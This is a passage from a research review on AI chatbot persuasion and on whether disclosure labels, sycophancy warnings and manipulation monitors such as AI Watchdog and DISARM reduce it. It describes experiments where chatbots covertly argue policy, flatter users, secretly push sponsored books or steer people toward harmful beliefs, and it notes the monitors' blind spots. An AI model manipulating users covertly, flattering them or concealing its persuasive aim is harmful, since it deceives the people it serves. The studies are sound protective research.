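Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, ran an experiment with 1,500 British adults in late July 2026. Each participant talked with a chatbot about one of 60 policies, and everyone knew the chatbot was contacting them on behalf of a campaign promoting the policy. The chatbot used the fact-based instructions that had worked best in the earlier British experiments, including an order not to reveal its goal.

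One group saw no disclosure. A second saw the European Commission's "AI generated" badge on a card before the conversation and a banner repeating the message throughout. The third saw the same badge, a statement that the chatbot had instructions to change their opinion, the position it would argue for, and the opening of those instructions. Participants had to stay on the card for at least 10 seconds.

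| Disclosure | Shift toward the chatbot's position (points out of 100) |
|---|---|
| None | 12.6 |
| "AI-generated" label | 13.1 |
| Label and the chatbot's instructions | 6.3 |

The label had no detectable effect, and the experiment was large enough to rule out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Of the people who saw the label, 98 percent remembered it. But 98 or 99 percent of every group, including the group without a label, already knew they were talking with an AI. This fits the persuasion knowledge model, because only the instructions gave people new information.

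People who saw the chatbot's instructions reported arguing against it in their heads more often and found it more manipulative, but they weren't reliably angrier, which suggests that they resisted by thinking rather than out of resentment. However, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured these reactions after the change in opinion, so they can't establish which caused which. The researchers disclosed the goal, the method and the order to hide the goal together, so it's unclear whether one of these alone would have been enough. Since Orchinik and Rand's general warning did about as well, most of the detail may be unnecessary.

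People who saw the campaign's instructions were less persuaded, considered its methods less acceptable, and supported stronger penalties against it. Campaigns therefore have good reason to keep their instructions private unless the law requires disclosure.

### What European law requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2, 2026, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026). It requires chatbot providers to make sure users know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious from context. Fines for violations can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, according to Mondaq (2026).

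Article 50 therefore requires the kind of disclosure that had no effect on persuasion in the British experiment. The experiment doesn't show that the rule is useless, because its participants knew they were talking with a chatbot. Someone exchanging messages with an apparent neighbor on social media may not know they are talking with an AI, and a label would tell them. The label might not make an argument less convincing, though, since the AI dialogues in Boissin and colleagues' experiment worked about as well on people who thought they were talking with a human expert.

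Rauchfleisch and Jungherr propose adding a disclosure of intent to the existing rule. They base the proposal on the EU's regulation on political advertising, which requires advertisers to identify political ads, name the sponsor, and explain the main criteria when they use personal data to choose an audience. The regulation doesn't cover chatbots.

### Agreement and shopping

Both political experiments mainly tested chatbots that argued for a position. Rumors often work differently, because people are glad to hear them. The nearest test of this is *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied chatbots that flatter their users and agree with them. In the experiment, 2,610 people told a chatbot about a real conflict with someone they knew. The chatbot had been instructed to treat the user's behavior as justified.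 Some participants saw a banner above the chat identifying the chatbot as AI. Others saw a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, and one group's warning also included the harm this can do to relationships.

The simple AI label again had no detectable effect. The warnings about flattery lowered people's trust in the chatbot and made it seem less objective, but people were no less convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to apologize. A small benefit is still possible, since the data were compatible with a reduction of up to 0.2 standard deviations in that conviction. Still, the result is a bad sign for warnings against falsehoods that fit what people already believe, because someone who learns that a chatbot flatters its users can trust it less and still think it happens to be right about them.

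Rauchfleisch and Jungherr offer some contrary evidence. Their chatbot also tried to strengthen the views of people who already supported the policy, and they found no sign that the disclosure's effect depended on initial support. But neither experiment tested a story about a group that people resent, which differs from a policy they mildly favor.

A warning also did little in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a fifth of an e-book catalog as sponsored and let 2,012 frequent readers choose a book. Of the people who used an ordinary search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22 percent chose one, compared with 61 percent of those who used a chatbot instructed to push the sponsored books. When the researchers told people in advance that the chatbot would promote some books and labeled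 each sponsored book "Sponsored," 56 percent still chose one, and the drop from 61 percent could be due to chance.

The low stakes may partly explain this, because choosing the wrong free e-book does little harm, and Wood and Quinn found that warnings fail on subjects with few consequences. They can't be the whole explanation, because the British participants rated their policies only about 43 out of 100 for importance, and the disclosure still halved the shift. People also may not have minded the persuasion, since a sponsored book can still be good. Readers may enjoy a rumor enough not to care who is promoting it.

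### Flagging manipulation as it happens

A warning can also appear at the moment an AI uses a persuasion tactic. AI Watchdog, a system built by Poonsiriwong and colleagues, shows an animated dog beside the chat window. After each reply, a separate language model checks the conversation for five tactics: flattery, favoring a brand, pretending to have human experiences, slipping in topics the user didn't ask about, and encouraging something harmful. If the model detects one, the dog barks and displays a short question inviting the user to think again. Because the monitor is separate from the chatbot, it can work without the chatbot company's cooperation.

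In the trip-planning experiment, people without the tool followed 71.7 percent of the manipulative recommendations, and people who got alerts they could dismiss followed 53.7 percent. When choosing between two real Paris hotels, half of the people without the tool picked the more expensive, lower-rated hotel that the chatbot favored, compared with 13 percent of those who got dismissible alerts. People who had to type a response to each alert before continuing followed 63 percent of the manipulative recommendations, which was not reliably different from either of the other groups. The groups were small, so these figures are rough.

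Few participants recognized the manipulation. They could flag any suspicious message, but 80 percent flagged none, and those who got alerts flagged no more than the rest. So the alerts seem to have changed people's choices without making them better at spotting manipulative tactics, whereas the warnings about flattery changed people's opinions of the chatbot but not its influence on them.

Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, tested a more detailed tool with 488 Americans. Participants asked a chatbot for advice on a subject they were unsure about, such as managing money, and the chatbot secretly steered them toward a harmful conclusion. After its third reply, a notice warned some participants that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, the tool tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic, and clicking the tag highlighted the wording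 and explained the hidden aim. Belief in the harmful claim rose by 15.3 points without the tool and by 3.3 points with it, a 78 percent smaller increase.

This is the largest protective effect in these experiments, and it concerned how true people thought a statement was, which is closer to belief in a rumor than a policy opinion is. But the chatbot planned each tactic before writing, and the tool read that plan, which no real defender would have. When the researchers tried to detect the tactics from the text alone, two of them agreed only moderately on 100 replies, and a language model's answers matched theirs barely more often than chance. The 78 percent therefore shows what could be achieved with a nearly perfect detector, which nobody has built.

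AI Watchdog detected tactics from the text, but the chatbot in the experiment used obvious ones, like claiming to remember the smell of bread in Paris. Even so, among people who got dismissable alerts, the detector raised about four alerts per person on replies that weren't scripted to be manipulative, so roughly one alert in three was false by that standard. Neither tool would necessarily catch a chatbot that misleads with true facts, because that requires knowing the subject as well as the conversation.

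A false alarm can also reduce confidence in a good answer. In the DISARM experiment, general trust in AI fell both with and without the tool, but the belief that AI assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further among participants who had the tool. Orchinik and Rand's short paragraph had no such measurable effect, perhaps because it came without an extended demonstration.

### Accurate persuasion, time and habit

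A warning that makes people resist false arguments may also make them resist true ones. The dialogues that reduced conspiracy beliefs were also AI persuasion, and they are less persuasive to people who distrust AI. In Costello and colleagues' first experiment, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief by 13.6 points and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. If a warning cut both effects by 48 percent, it would prevent 6.5 points of harm and remove 5.8 points of benefit.

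This calculation assumes that the warning works equally well against both, which nobody has tested. People might keep listening to a chatbot that offers checkable evidence and lose patience with one that doesn't. Orchinik and Rand measured trust in AI overall, which doesn't settle the question, and they leave persuasion for good causes to future research. They also caution that their political questions had reasonable arguments on both sides, so warnings may work differently on factual beliefs. Researchers could warn half of a sample, have the chatbot argue for true claims with some people and false claims with others, and compare how well the warned and unwarned groups tell true claims from false ones.

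Everyone in these experiments also received the warning just before or during the conversation, and the researchers measured its effect immediately. No one knows whether a warning still works on a conversation a month later, or whether warned people are still less persuaded a month after the conversation. The effect of a general warning may fade, as the effect of prebunking does.

A notice on every conversation would keep people from forgetting the warning, but people stop noticing warnings that appear all the time, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr acknowledge. Participants in their study saw the card only once, for a compulsory 10 seconds. People who spend several hours a week with a chatbot would probably learn to click through the notice. A notice that appears only when the operator has given the chatbot a persuasive goal would stay informative for longer.

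### How much persuasion would remain

A simple formula combines these problems:

remaining persuasion = P × (1 − coverage × reduction × retention)

P is the shift in opinion without a warning. Coverage is the share of persuasive conversations in which the user has been warned, and reduction is how much a fresh warning cuts the shift. Retention is the share of that reduction that remains when the conversation takes place.

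These illustrative figures use P = 12.6 from the British experiment and a reduction of 48 percent from the American ones. If a public campaign reaches everyone, but only 30 percent remember it when they talk with a persuasive chatbot, the remaining shift is 12.6 × (1 − 1 × 0.48 × 0.30), or 10.8 points. If a fresh notice appears in 95 percent of persuasive conversations, the remaining shift is 12.6 × (1 − 0.95 × 0.48 × 1), or 6.9 points.

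| Warning | Coverage | Retention | Remaining shift (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – | 12.6 |
| Campaign that reaches everyone | 100% | 30% | 10.8 |
| Campaign that reaches 60 percent of people | 60% | 30% | 11.5 |
| Notice in nearly every conversation | 95% | 100% | 6.9 |
| The same notice, half ignored through habit | 95% | 50% | 9.7 |
| Notice that most operators leave out | 20% | 100% | 11.4 |

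The notice in nearly every conversation would leave 5.5 or 8.2 points, instead of 6.9, if the true reduction is at one end or the other of Orchinik and Rand's range. The formula assumes that people who remember a campaign are as easy to persuade as everyone else. If they were already the most suspicious, the campaign would achieve less.

On these figures, a notice is much better than a campaign if nearly every operator displays it, and worse if fewer than 30 percent do. A hostile operator has no reason to display it. Anyone running an open model on their own computers can leave the notice out or show one that gives a false purpose, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and open to audit. If 95 percent of persuasive conversations came from operators who obeyed the rule, the average over all conversations would look good, but the hostile operators' conversations,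 which matter most for rumor control, would still shift opinion by the full 12.6 points.

Notices could even help hostile operators, because if honest campaigns always disclose their aims, users may assume that a chatbot without a notice isn't trying to persuade them. The experiments didn't test this, but it is a good reason to combine notices with a public campaign explaining that some chatbots hide their purpose. The public campaign reaches people whichever chatbot they use next, so in the example it would reduce the hostile operators' effect from 12.6 to 10.8 points. A tool like AI Watchdog also works without the operator's consent, but people have to install it, and those who do will probably already be wary.

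Hiding a chatbot's purpose does make it less persuasive. When Salvi and colleagues told their chatbot to promote sponsored books without being noticed, 41 percent of people chose one, compared with 61 percent when it promoted them openly. Concealment removed about half of the chatbot's advantage over an ordinary search page. If warnings make the public quick to notice pushy chatbots, hostile operators may have to accept a similar loss of influence. But the discreet chatbot still led far more people to choose sponsored books than the search page did, and only 15 percent of its users reported noticing any bias.
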